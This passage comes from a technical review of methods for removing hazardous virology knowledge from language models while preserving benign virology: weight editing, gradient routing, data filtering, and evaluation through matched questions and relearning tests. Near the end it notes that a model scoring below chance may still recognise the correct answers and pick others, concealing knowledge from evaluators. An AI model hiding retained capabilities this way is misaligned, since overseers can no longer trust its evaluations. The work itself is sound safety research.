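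Closed-form surgery did worse on compliance. On Qwen it changed almost nothing, and on Gemma it raised compliance from 30.6% to 40.9%. The two-neuron example suggests that one weakness is subtracting the raw hazardous activations instead of an estimate of h. Those activations lie along (1.6, 0.8), which is mostly virology, and P⊥ then blocks the virology part of the edit. The remaining edit shrinks the matrix's response to the enhancement text by a fifth. The slanted edit −W h qᵀ would make that response identical to the response to ordinary virology.

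### Null-space editing and causal localization

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, use almost the same protected space as OBU but a more forceful edit. Their method, UUE, inserts a square matrix after the feed-forward part of selected layers, which at first passes its input through unchanged. For each token of a forget text, UUE finds the small shift in activation that would make the model more confident in the original answer, and then aims for the opposite of the shifted activation. Let H_F hold the forget activations in its columns and A the shifted ones. The change E to the inserted matrix minimises

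‖(I + E)H_F + A‖² + λ‖E‖²

under the condition E = EN, where N projects onto the directions that retained text barely uses. The solution is a single formula of the ridge-regression type:

E = −(H_F + A) H_Fᵀ N (H_F H_Fᵀ N + λI)⁻¹

If N H_F = 0, the forget texts lie entirely within the space of retained text, so E is zero and the method does nothing. This is safer than returning an arbitrary answer, which a ridge regression did when given identical labels.

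UUE removed more hazardous knowledge than OBU, but the accompanying loss of general knowledge varied greatly between models. On Zephyr-7B, biology accuracy fell from 64.5% to 37.0% and MMLU from 60.8% to 48.7%. On the larger Yi-34B, biology accuracy fell from 75.3% to 45.2%, but MMLU fell only from 72.6% to 71.0%. A larger network may be better able to represent hazardous and benign knowledge separately, but two models are too few to establish that.

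There is some reason to doubt the comparison with other methods on Zephyr. Li and colleagues' method lowers the MMLU score by 18 points in Wang and colleagues' tests, but Li and colleagues had reported a loss of less than 2 points and stronger forgetting. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues focused on MMLU topics close to the hazardous ones. They also ran no relearning test. The inserted matrix is a further problem for anyone who publishes weights, because deleting it restores the original model. Multiplying it into the preceding matrix would solve that.

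*Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) comes closest to estimating h before editing. Its method, LOCUS, rewrites each hazardous question as a benign one on the same topic. It swaps activations between the two versions, one module at a time, to find the modules where the swap most changes the model's preference for the correct hazardous answer. In those modules, it takes the difference between the two versions' activations. The topic cancels out, as the birds did in Fel and colleagues' images, so the differences estimate the hazardous directions V_h without a regression.

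LOCUS then removes from V_h whatever lies in a separately estimated benign space V_u, calls the result Q after making its columns perpendicular, and edits the weights:

Q = orth[(I − V_uV_uᵀ)V_h]

W′ = W(I − λQQᵀ)

Here λ sets the strength of the edit. A final round of training pushes the hazardous scores down further. It removes the part of the forget gradients that lies along the retain gradients and changes only about 1% of the weights in the chosen modules.

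On Qwen3-8B, LOCUS lowered the average WMDP score from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of the model's general ability, measured on five broad benchmarks. Plain gradient ascent lowered the score to 39.8% but kept only 87.4% of general ability. Projection accounts for little of this advantage. When Das and Roy compared edits at a WMDP score of about 43%, the model kept 95.7% of its general ability with projection and 94.8% without it. Restricting the edit to a few modules and weights probably mattered more.

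Unlike the other studies, Das and Roy also measured how much the hazardous and benign spaces overlap. The average squared cosine was between 0.19 and 0.32, whereas chance would give no more than 0.016 for a benign space of at most 64 dimensions in an input of 4,096. Hazardous and benign knowledge therefore share directions far more than unrelated features would. This overlap limits the edit, because removing Q leaves the part of each hazardous direction that lies in the benign space, which on average is 44 to 57% of its length. That may be why LOCUS needs the extra training.

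The extra training loses some of its protection because it changes only the weights on a list. For example, an update of (1, −1) has no overlap with a retain gradient of (1, 1). If the second weight is not on the list, the update becomes (1, 0), which does overlap with the gradient. Das and Roy acknowledge this and recommend measuring the remaining overlap. They also train with a version of Adam after an ordinary projection, a combination that did not preserve orthogonality in the earlier example.

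In the relearning tests, all methods started from a WMDP score of about 40%. The score recovered more slowly with LOCUS than with the other methods, but it still recovered.

### Retained data as control variables

These methods differ most in what they hold fixed. Suppose a layer has four neurons, which respond to technical language, virology, enhancement in general and one hazardous fact, the target. A text stating the target fact produces activations of (1, 1, 1, 1), and a text stating another hazardous fact produces (1, 1, 1, 0). Ordinary virology text produces (1, 1, 0, 0), and general technical text produces (1, 0, 0, 0). The table shows how strongly one forgetting step on the target fact changes the layer's output for each text, depending on which controls the developer removes from the update.

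| Controls | General technical text | Ordinary virology | Another hazardous fact | Target fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Generic text | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Matched virology queries | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| What hazardous texts have in common | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Generic text, which Wang and colleagues used for WMDP, omits the most important control. It protects ordinary language, but a third of the impact still falls on virology. Li and colleagues had a reason to prefer such text, since their retain loss conflicted with the forget loss whenever the two sets had much in common. A projection avoids that conflict, so the reason no longer applies. Adding more generic text doesn't help much. Wang and colleagues found that general ability and retained answers suffered only when they drastically cut the number of encyclopaedia passages. Those passages barely cover virology, so this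 result doesn't show how well virology is preserved.

Matched queries are the closest counterpart to the joint regression because they control for virology directly, and the update still carries over to hazardous facts outside the forget set. The risk is over-control, because a "benign" query can protect part of the hazard from removal, as the label for how a virus spreads could. Over-control could explain why OBU failed to reduce hazardous knowledge on most models, but a simpler possible explanation is that the last quarter of the attention layers is the wrong place to look for facts.

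The frequent components of hazardous texts are the strictest controls. Using them makes CIR's results robust and protects virology without anyone having to label it. But it also protects h, so forgetting one hazardous fact doesn't affect the others, and CIR needs a sentence about every fact it is meant to remove.

None of the studies compared these choices on one model with everything else held equal. Until one does, a sensible default is to use both generic text and matched neighbours, and to have subject experts check that the neighbours are benign. Before training, the developer can project the retained gradients out of the forget gradient and record the share of its squared length that remains, which equals 1 − R² from regressing the forget gradient on the retained ones. If matched neighbours reduce this share to a few per cent, the forget texts are mostly ordinary virology, and the developer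 needs texts more specific to the hazard before trying a stronger update.

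## Training a network so that the hazardous part is easier to remove

The separability checks can fail because none of the texts contain the hazard without virology, a problem that better texts can fix. They can also fail because the network stores both abilities in the same directions and weights, so no edit can remove much of the hazard without damaging virology. A developer who still controls the training can avoid this second problem by either steering the hazardous knowledge into weights reserved for deletion or keeping the hazardous text out of the training data.

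### Reserving weights for the hazard

In ordinary training, every text can change every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) proposed multiplying the gradients by a mask that depends on the text, so that the developer decides which texts change which parts of the network. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) developed this into Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM).

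Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every transformer block. A block contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer made of hidden units. In a model with 254 million parameters, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each block. Training then treats three groups of text differently:

| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
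|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | Run the whole network | Zero the gradients of all unreserved weights | Reserved only |
| Confidently benign | Zero the reserved weights | Ordinary | Unreserved only |
| Everything else | Run the whole network | Ordinary | All |

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. Training on the confidently benign texts prepares the network for this because it learns to work without those weights.

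The original form of gradient routing masked activation gradients instead of weight gradients. This altered what the remaining weights learned and still let hazardous text change some of the weights that survive deletion. Masking the weight gradients directly avoids both problems.

### What happens to unlabelled hazardous text

Labelled hazardous text never changes the weights that are kept after removal, so with perfect labels SGTM has no advantage over leaving that text out of training. It could have an advantage when some hazardous text is unlabelled. Cloud and colleagues observed an effect they call absorption, in which reserved weights that have learned a topic from labelled text also tend to learn from related unlabelled text.

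A model with two weights shows how this could work. It predicts a hazardous fact with strength w + v, where v is the reserved weight, to be deleted after training, and w is kept. Both start at zero, and each text that states the fact increases the weights it can update in proportion to the remaining error, 1 − w − v. If 80% of these texts are labelled and update only v, while the other 20% update both weights, v grows five times as fast as w. Training stops at v = 5/6 and w = 1/6, so deleting v leaves a sixth of the full strength. If the developer had instead filtered out the labelled texts, training on the remaining 20% would eventually have raised w to 1, the full strength.

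By the same arithmetic, deleting v can damage the model's knowledge of virology. In the corpus of 1,000 texts, 90% of those that teach virology are hazardous. A virology fact learned from them would have only 1/11 of its strength in w, and deleting v would remove the rest. The confidently benign group prevents this if it includes texts that state the fact, because those texts train w with v switched off until w can predict the fact alone. Expert-checked virology therefore belongs in that group. For the same reason, hazardous text that slips into the group does more harm than hazardous text left among "everything else".

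Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and was higher in smaller models.

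Shilov and colleagues' explanation of the mechanism is incomplete. Unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the reserved weights, as expected from absorption, but the surviving weights received updates of similar size from both languages. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. The two languages were also easy to separate because they have far fewer words in common than virology and pathogen enhancement do.

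Cloud and colleagues tried something closer to the virology problem in a model with 700 million parameters. They sent the gradients for 20 tokens, including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 hidden units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss on papers about hazardous biology by 1.69, but raised the loss on ordinary educational web text by 1.94. After a short repair on ordinary text and retraining on two of the hazardous papers, the loss was still 0.18 higher on the hazardous papers and 0.03 higher on the web text. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the measurement barely changed the increase on the hazardous papers, so the effect extended beyond the chosen words. But these words are as common in ordinary virology as in enhancement, and the experiment did not test ordinary virology separately.

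### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained the 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, which gives each article one main topic, so articles on medicine still contained unlabelled biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter that dropped the biology articles and a strict filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

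The table converts each model's loss into compute. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 38% less compute.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because the compute saved by filtering was used to train on more general text. Even the weak filter reduced knowledge of neighbouring subjects, since biology articles also teach some medicine and chemistry.

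SGTM removed the most biology knowledge, but it also reduced performance on the neighbouring subjects much more than the weak filter did. Absorption probably explains part of this, because medical articles are similar enough to biology that the model stores some of their content in the reserved weights. Shilov and colleagues emphasise that at any given loss on the neighbouring subjects, SGTM had the higher biology loss. That supports SGTM if the last few per cent of biology knowledge is dangerous, but otherwise the weak filter gives a more useful model.

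SGTM also resisted relearning. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of an ordinary model. This took 92 million biology tokens after SGTM or the strict filter, 85 million after the weak filter, and 13 million after RMU, the method that Li and colleagues introduced with the WMDP benchmark. SGTM's slightly poorer general ability could have slowed its relearning, so they also compared it with filtered models whose training was stopped early, at the same general loss. In that comparison, relearning took about as long after SGTM as after the weak filter, although the SGTM model's loss fell faster at first, which suggests that part of the removal was superficial.

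All of these results are measurements of loss. The models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP, so the experiment doesn't show whether SGTM would stop a capable model from answering hazardous questions.

### Unlearning from more and less entangled models

SGTM can also help a developer who doesn't delete the reserved weights. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) used SGTM in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* to test whether entanglement makes ordinary unlearning more damaging. Earlier studies had varied the texts or the unlearning method, so they couldn't isolate the effect of the model.

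They trained six models of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, with the same split between biology, adjacent subjects and everything else. The models used ordinary training first, then SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of their training steps. If the two kinds of step had been mixed throughout, absorption would have separated biology substantially even at low percentages of SGTM.

To check that entanglement varied as intended, Wybitul and colleagues averaged the final-layer activations over each of 1,024 passages and measured how separate the averages were for different subjects. On all three measures they used, biology moved away from the other subjects as the share of SGTM steps rose. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, leaving three models more entangled and three less. Biology separated from the adjacent subjects about two thirds as much as from unrelated ones. The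 adjacent and unrelated subjects also moved apart, though three to four times less, perhaps because SGTM had absorbed unlabelled biology from the adjacent articles.

They then applied three unlearning methods to every model:

- WGA raises the loss on biology text, especially on words that the model predicts confidently, and lowers it on unrelated text.
- WDR trains on unrelated text while pushing the weights away from their original values.
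- RMU pushes the activations on biology text towards random directions and holds the activations on unrelated text in place.

Each method ran with four to six settings and five random seeds per setting. The table compares the damage when biology loss had risen by 0.4.

| Method | Damage to unrelated text in the less entangled models | Damage to adjacent subjects in the less entangled models |
|---|---|---|
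| WGA | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| WDR | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping errors | Slightly lower, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear difference |

The baseline is the model with no SGTM training. RMU did so little damage to any model that the fourfold reduction is small in absolute terms, and the model with 20% SGTM steps did about as well as the less entangled ones. WDR never uses biology text, so it cannot directly target biology, which may be why separation helped it least.

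Adjacent subjects were the harder test because unlearning damages subjects closer to biology more, and none of the three methods had text from those subjects to preserve. The fourfold reduction in this damage with WGA is therefore the most encouraging result for virology, although medicine and chemistry are still much further from biology than pathogen enhancement is from virology.

Wybitul and colleagues say that they could not change entanglement alone, because altering the training may have changed other properties of the models. These may include where the knowledge is stored, since SGTM concentrates biology in a few known weights, and how much biology the models knew before unlearning. Shilov and colleagues found that a model with full SGTM training had an 85% compute penalty on biology before they deleted anything, so a 0.4 rise in biology loss may mean different things for different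 models. The five seeds varied only the unlearning, so there was only one trained model at each level of entanglement. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of training reduces collateral damage, but weaker evidence that entanglement is the reason.

### Leaving the hazardous text out

Filtering the training data is simpler than routing it, and researchers have tested filtering on larger models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on hazardous biology. Their strong filter dropped every document with at least two of these terms, which removed about 8.4% of the main training set. A weaker filter did the same in the main stage, but in a shorter final stage it kept flagged documents that a trained classifier classified as benign.

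| Filter | WMDP biology, without easily guessed questions | WMDP biology, without seeing the options | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weaker | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Both filters reduced hazardous knowledge substantially, and the weaker one did so with almost no loss on MMLU. The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of hazardous biology, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood. But they could still use hazardous information in the prompt.

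The harm to ordinary virology is less clear. The blocked terms included "inactivated vaccine", "memory b cells" and "bioinformatics", which are common in harmless papers. On a test set where 36% of the documents were hazardous, 56% of the documents that the term list flagged were benign. That share would be higher in a real corpus, where hazardous documents are rarer. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in abilities unrelated to biology. But their test of benign biology used school and college questions and left out virology, so it could miss damage to the benign subject closest to the hazardous material.

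Dropping whole documents wastes benign content when it occurs alongside hazardous content. In the corpus of 1,000 texts, a perfect document filter would discard 450 of the 500 texts that teach virology. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered individual tokens to try to remove medicine but keep biology in models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. One version leaves medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. The other also replaces those tokens with a placeholder.

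The document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. It also missed medical passages in other documents, since 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token. An ordinary model could match the medical loss of the largest model filtered with the placeholder version using about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

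Token filtering also did less harm to biology than document filtering when Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of both filters in a model with 521 million parameters, giving a lower biology loss at every level of medical loss. In the largest models, token filtering slightly lowered scores on multiple-choice biology questions, about as much as document filtering did, and left scores in other subjects unchanged. However, their definition of medicine included virology, so the experiment shows that a model can lose its knowledge of medicine and virology while keeping most other biology, which is much easier than removing a small part of virology.

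### What the labels must show, and when to choose

A filter must classify every document or token, and the model can learn from any hazardous text it misses. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and adding a few more random errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold catches more hazardous text but also removes more benign text. Larger models can partly make up for that loss by learning the benign subject from the remaining text, but the strictest filters still lowered performance in every area tested.

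Token labels are easier to get than they may seem. Rathi and Radford marked tokens that strongly activated at least two medical features in another model, extended the marks to neighbouring tokens, and trained a small classifier on these labels. Classifiers trained on labels for whole documents or sentences worked nearly as well. Experts on pathogen enhancement could therefore label passages and let a classifier label the individual tokens, though nobody has tested this on two subjects so closely related.

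SGTM needs reliable samples of hazardous and benign text, but it can leave uncertain text unlabelled. In the bilingual experiment, Shilov and colleagues simulated classifiers of varying quality. SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did whenever the classifier missed some of it, with the largest advantage when the classifier caught 40 to 80% of the Spanish, but it usually reduced English ability more. A developer with a good token classifier should probably filter, while one who expects to miss much of the hazardous text has more reason to use SGTM. No study has directly compared SGTM with token filtering.

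With either method, someone still has to decide which parts of virology are hazardous. Cloud and colleagues note that general biology includes much of the knowledge needed to make biological weapons, and that removing an ability may necessarily harm others that depend on the same knowledge. Routing may reduce that harm, but it cannot prevent it when a benign ability really does need the same knowledge as the hazardous one.

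The developer has to choose either method before pretraining or early in it. Filtering became about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford started it 40% of the way through. SGTM may allow a later start, since Wybitul and colleagues' model with 40% ordinary training was already among the less entangled ones, but they didn't test deletion after a late start. Since there is no finished network to check at that stage, a developer could run the separability checks on an earlier or smaller model trained on similar text, although the larger model might represent the concepts differently.

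With either method, the developer can also give vetted researchers a more knowledgeable version. After filtering, the developer can train a separate copy on the text that was removed. With SGTM, the developer can keep a copy from before the deletion, but the standard settings make that copy poor at biology. Shilov and colleagues found that looser masking reduced this copy's biology penalty from 85% to 30%, while the penalty after deletion was still 88%.

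## Judging whether the hazard is gone and the benign ability intact

A developer who has edited a model still has to find out what it can do. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider simple scores useful for comparing methods but inadequate when safety depends on the removal, because there are many ways to draw knowledge out of a model. The following tests run from the simplest to the most demanding:

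1. Ask questions with and without the hazard, and with and without the benign concept.
2. Score the benign subjects nearest the hazard separately from general knowledge.
3. Ask for free answers as well as multiple-choice ones.
4. Train the model further and see whether the knowledge returns.

Every test needs the unedited model for comparison. A model that never learned the hazardous material is an even better baseline, but developers rarely have one of the same size.

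### Four kinds of question

| | Involves virology | Does not involve virology |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Pathogen enhancement: should fall to chance | Hazardous laboratory technique: should fall to chance |
| Harmless | Ordinary virology: should stay the same | Other subjects: should stay the same |

Comparing WMDP with MMLU mostly compares the top left cell of this table with the bottom right, so an edit that removed all of the model's virology knowledge could pass. Comparing enhancement with ordinary virology holds virology fixed, as the joint regression did. The top right cell detects an edit that blocks hazardous answers only when virology is present.

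*ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,583 matched pairs covering 68 concepts, such as cybersecurity and disinformation. Each pair matches a harmful prompt and GPT-3.5's harmful answer with a benign question and answer of similar length and structure. GPT-5 identified a concept in the harmful prompt that also has benign uses, then wrote the benign question and answer about it. Kale and Harris trained models on both kinds of answer, then tried to remove the harmful kind. A language model rated the trained models' new answers for helpfulness and harmfulness. The separation score is helpfulness minus harmfulness.

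| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both kinds of answer | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on benign answers and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained on benign answers only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The best unlearning method, RMU, achieved half the separation of the model that never saw the harmful answers. Gradient ascent made the model much less harmful but also much less helpful. Refusal training did better than any unlearning method, but these scores can't show whether a model that refuses has lost the knowledge. Developers should report both parts of the score, since a separation of 0.4 could mean 0.4 minus 0 or 1.0 minus 0.6.

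ConceptGuard leaves out inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism, so it provides little direct evidence about pathogen enhancement. Different models wrote the harmful and benign answers, so a method could tell them apart by style. How well the methods separated the two depended more on the concept and the model than on the method, so a good result on one model is weak evidence about another. Chemical synthesis, one of the concepts closest to hazardous biology, was among the three worst-separated concepts for two of the four methods on Llama.

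Real prompts can also mix the two kinds of content. The toxin in Botox treats migraines but could also serve as a weapon, so a question about the treatment doesn't clearly belong in either the forget set or the retain set. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) give this example in *BLUR*, which adds tests of such overlap to four existing benchmarks. For WMDP, they put a hazardous question and an unrelated college-level question in the same prompt, and scored from 0 to 1 how much of the original model's answer to the college question reappeared. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the score was 0.23 when the college question stood alone and 0.06 in the combined prompt. The score fell by more than two thirds for all five unlearning methods they tried. But the results don't include the unedited model's score on combined prompts, and answering two questions at once may lower that too.

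A second BLUR test is easier to interpret. Hu and colleagues replaced one wrong option in general-knowledge questions with a term common in the hazardous texts. This lowered accuracy after RMU from 61% to 50%, although the right answer stayed the same. With the other methods, accuracy changed by less than 2 points. After RMU, the model evidently reacts to hazardous vocabulary even in a question about algebra. A virologist's harmless questions will routinely contain such terms, so the test set for ordinary virology should contain them too.

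### Near neighbours and general knowledge

The figures in this audit are invented. A developer removes a hazardous ability from a model and tests the model before and after on the same four-option questions.

| Test | Questions | Before | After | Benign loss per point of hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge | 1,000 | 60% | 27% | |
| General knowledge | 14,000 | 65.0% | 64.8% | 0.006 |
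| Neighbouring benign knowledge | 500 | 70% | 62% | 0.24 |

Chance is 25%, so the edit removed 33 of the 35 points above chance. General knowledge lost 0.2 points, or 0.2/33 = 0.006 per point of hazard removed. Neighbouring knowledge lost 8 points, or 8/33 = 0.24 per point, 40 times as much. Someone who saw only the first two rows would conclude that the edit did very little damage to benign knowledge.

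The average MMLU score hides damage to a single subject such as virology, because an 8-point loss in one of 57 equally weighted subjects lowers the average by only 0.14 points.

The ratio is most useful for comparing edits that remove about the same amount of hazard. It becomes unstable when an edit removes very little hazard, and removing the last few points of hazard may damage more benign ability than removing the first few. The neighbouring questions should also range from subjects close to the hazard to more distant ones, for example from viral replication and vaccine design to general cell biology. If the loss is confined to the closest subjects, the developer can judge whether it is acceptable.

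### Recognising an answer and producing one

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, wrote each test question in a multiple-choice version, which tests whether a model can recognise the answer, and an open version, which tests whether it can produce it. They erased 18 concepts one at a time, including Harry Potter, World War II and cannabis, and scored similar subjects separately from MMLU. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. CRISP is a method that suppresses features found by a sparse autoencoder, and EMBER is the paper's addition to such methods.

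| Method | Erased concept, multiple choice | Erased concept, free answer | Similar subjects, multiple choice | Similar subjects, free answer | MMLU | Erased concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 84.4 | 67.1 | 92.4 | 79.3 | 65.0 | |
| RMU | 22.8 | 4.2 | 78.0 | 44.9 | 62.2 | 70 |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2 | 8.1 | 81.6 | 56.4 | 62.0 | 47 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 43.4 | 59.3 | 76 |
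| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9 | 10.8 | 79.2 | 56.0 | 60.4 | 52 |

These results closely resemble the invented audit. For each point of accuracy that RMU removed on the erased concept, multiple-choice accuracy fell by 0.05 points on MMLU and 0.23 points on similar subjects. With free answers, accuracy on similar subjects fell by 0.55 points, so multiple choice missed more than half of the damage there.

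The two formats can also give different results for the hazard. After CRISP, the model could produce only 4.8% of the answers about the erased concept but still recognised 36.9%, well above chance. A developer who tested only free answers would have concluded that the knowledge was almost gone.

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for benign knowledge, with retained claims surviving best in multiple-choice questions and worst in fill-in-the-blank ones. Forgetting was much weaker on questions that differed from those used in unlearning. The test for the hazard therefore needs both question formats and new wordings.

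EMBER is based on the idea that some knowledge is stored in the token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before its first layer. Most unlearning methods edit only later layers. If the embeddings for "Hogwarts" and "wand" still share a Harry Potter component, that component can help the model relearn the removed knowledge during further training.

EMBER first collects the embeddings of tokens from texts about the concept and from neutral texts. It approximates each embedding as a sum of shared features, with each feature limited to 1% of those tokens. It selects the features that occur mainly in tokens specific to the concept, has a language model check them, and subtracts them:

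new embedding = old embedding − δ × (sum of the concept's features in that token)

Here δ sets the strength of the edit. In Llama, the edit changed at most 174 tokens per concept, or 0.14% of the vocabulary. Adding noise to the same tokens left multiple-choice accuracy on the erased concept at 76.9%, compared with 45.8% for EMBER alone, so the direction of the edit matters, not just which tokens are edited.

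Subtracting a component can spare a word's other meanings. Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model, could still describe Prince Harry after Harry Potter was removed. But after Valentine's Day was removed from Llama, the model responded to a request for a romantic film with a repetitive loop. Pathogen enhancement shares most of its vocabulary with virology, so it may have few tokens of its own to edit. EMBER also works only on English tokens, which is a reason to test the edited model in other languages.

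### Whether the knowledge comes back

Further training can show whether an edit removed knowledge or only hid it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) trained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on other removed facts that the first set didn't help them guess. Sondej and Yang later used the same kind of held-out test for CIR.

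The tests covered three unlearning methods, including RMU, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The facts to be unlearned were the years of historical events and the answers to general-knowledge and WMDP questions, with overlapping WMDP items removed. In every case, retraining brought the unlearned model to at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached with the same training. This was strong evidence that the leading methods of 2024 mostly hid knowledge instead of removing it.

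The recovery rate includes lucky guesses, so it can overstate how much of the benign ability remains. If the original model scores 60%, an 88% recovery rate means the edited model scores 52.8%. With chance at 25%, the original model scores 35 points above chance and the edited model 27.8, so the edited model keeps 79% of the above-chance score.

Invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model before unlearning were an exception. After two of the methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, so accuracy must have been too. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31% accuracy. An earlier version of the dataset had given some names several birthdays, and correcting it reversed the conclusion. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post about the paper, Roger warns that tests on facts added by fine-tuning, such as TOFU's invented authors, may make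 unlearning look more reliable than it is.

Further training on harmless text can restore knowledge that a model has unlearned. Hu and colleagues trained unlearned models on text that did not contain the answers to the test questions. In the WMDP test with gradient ascent as the unlearning method, overlap with the original model's answers rose from 0.12 to 0.31 after training on text loosely related to the hazard, to 0.17 after college biology, and to 0.15 after meaningless filler. They concluded that related subject matter makes recovery easier.

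Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, attributed much of this pattern to how BLUR measured it. BLUR made a single pass through each set of text, so models given larger sets trained for longer, and recovery sometimes peaked partway through. When Yoon and colleagues trained on every set for the same number of steps and recorded the highest score, most of the advantage of related text disappeared.

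They suspected that sentence form mattered more, and tested this on TOFU by making a model unlearn a group of authors and then asking for their full names. Further training on other facts about the same authors brought back few names, even though the training text contained them. Training on name questions about different authors brought back many more. Unlearning had mainly suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers, so training on text with the same phrasing restored both the phrasing and the names.

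The remedy is to paraphrase the forget set before unlearning. With varied wording, 50 steps of gradient ascent were enough to stop any names from returning, and the average score on retained authors rose from 0.16 to 0.31. But the TOFU questions are unusually uniform, and the model learned the answers by fine-tuning. The texts used for WMDP differed only slightly in how closely their form matched the test questions. Sentence form is therefore a well-supported explanation for TOFU but a more tentative one for hazardous biology. Varying the wording is still worth doing because it takes little effort.

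A relearning test should give the same further training to the original model and, if possible, to one that never had the knowledge. The method being tested must also have removed much of the knowledge to begin with, which was mostly not the case in Ronchetti's test of OBU. A failure to recover the knowledge still doesn't prove removal, since a method could hide each fact separately. Deeb and Roger note that their design does not cover abilities such as programming, because a skill is hard to divide into independent facts.

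### What a low WMDP score shows

Evaluators score WMDP by taking the model's highest-probability option as its answer, as *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) describes. A score near 25% therefore shows that the model no longer favours the right options in this format, but not why. The model may have lost the knowledge, or the edit may have disrupted its handling of the whole subject or of multiple-choice questions that contain certain terms.

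A score clearly below 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test is a warning, because a model that does worse than guessing may still be detecting the correct answers and selecting others.

The forget texts, which developers use for unlearning, may also have little to do with the questions. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) searched these texts for words from the correct answers and found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. Of five cybersecurity matches examined closely, only one reflected shared knowledge. The paper estimates that the texts teach the answers to 10 to 15% of the cybersecurity questions. Five examples can't support a precise figure, but if the true share is near that low, a large fall in the cybersecurity score must come mostly from damage to cybersecurity knowledge in general.

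Guessable questions can distort relearning results too. Sondej and Yang looked at 28 cybersecurity questions. The correct option was the longest in 11 of the 21 questions (52%) where further training raised accuracy, but in only one of the other seven (14%). Some of the apparent recovery may therefore come from the model learning to pick long answers. The sample is small, but the result supports using the harder subset of biology questions that O'Brien and colleagues prepared, and making similar subsets for other subjects.

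WMDP measures proxies for dangerous knowledge. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may reconstruct a removed ability by combining benign facts it still knows. A developer who removes only the narrow target deliberately keeps many of those facts. Experts therefore need to test, under controlled conditions and without publishing the material, whether the model can help with longer tasks.

### Reporting uncertainty

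A score p on n questions has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). In the invented audit, the hazardous score of 27% on 1,000 questions has a margin of 2.8 points, which gives a range of 24.2 to 29.8%. The range includes the 25% expected from guessing, but this doesn't establish that the knowledge is gone. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest scores 25% + 75% × k, so the top of the range corresponds to a k of about 6%. Reporting that the model may still know up to about 6% of the answers is more informative than reporting no significant difference from chance.

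For benign losses, the developer should compare answers question by question. Suppose 60 of the 500 neighbouring questions changed from right to wrong and 20 changed from wrong to right. With a = 60 and c = 20, the standard error of the change is

√(a + c − (a − c)²/n) / n = 1.8 percentage points

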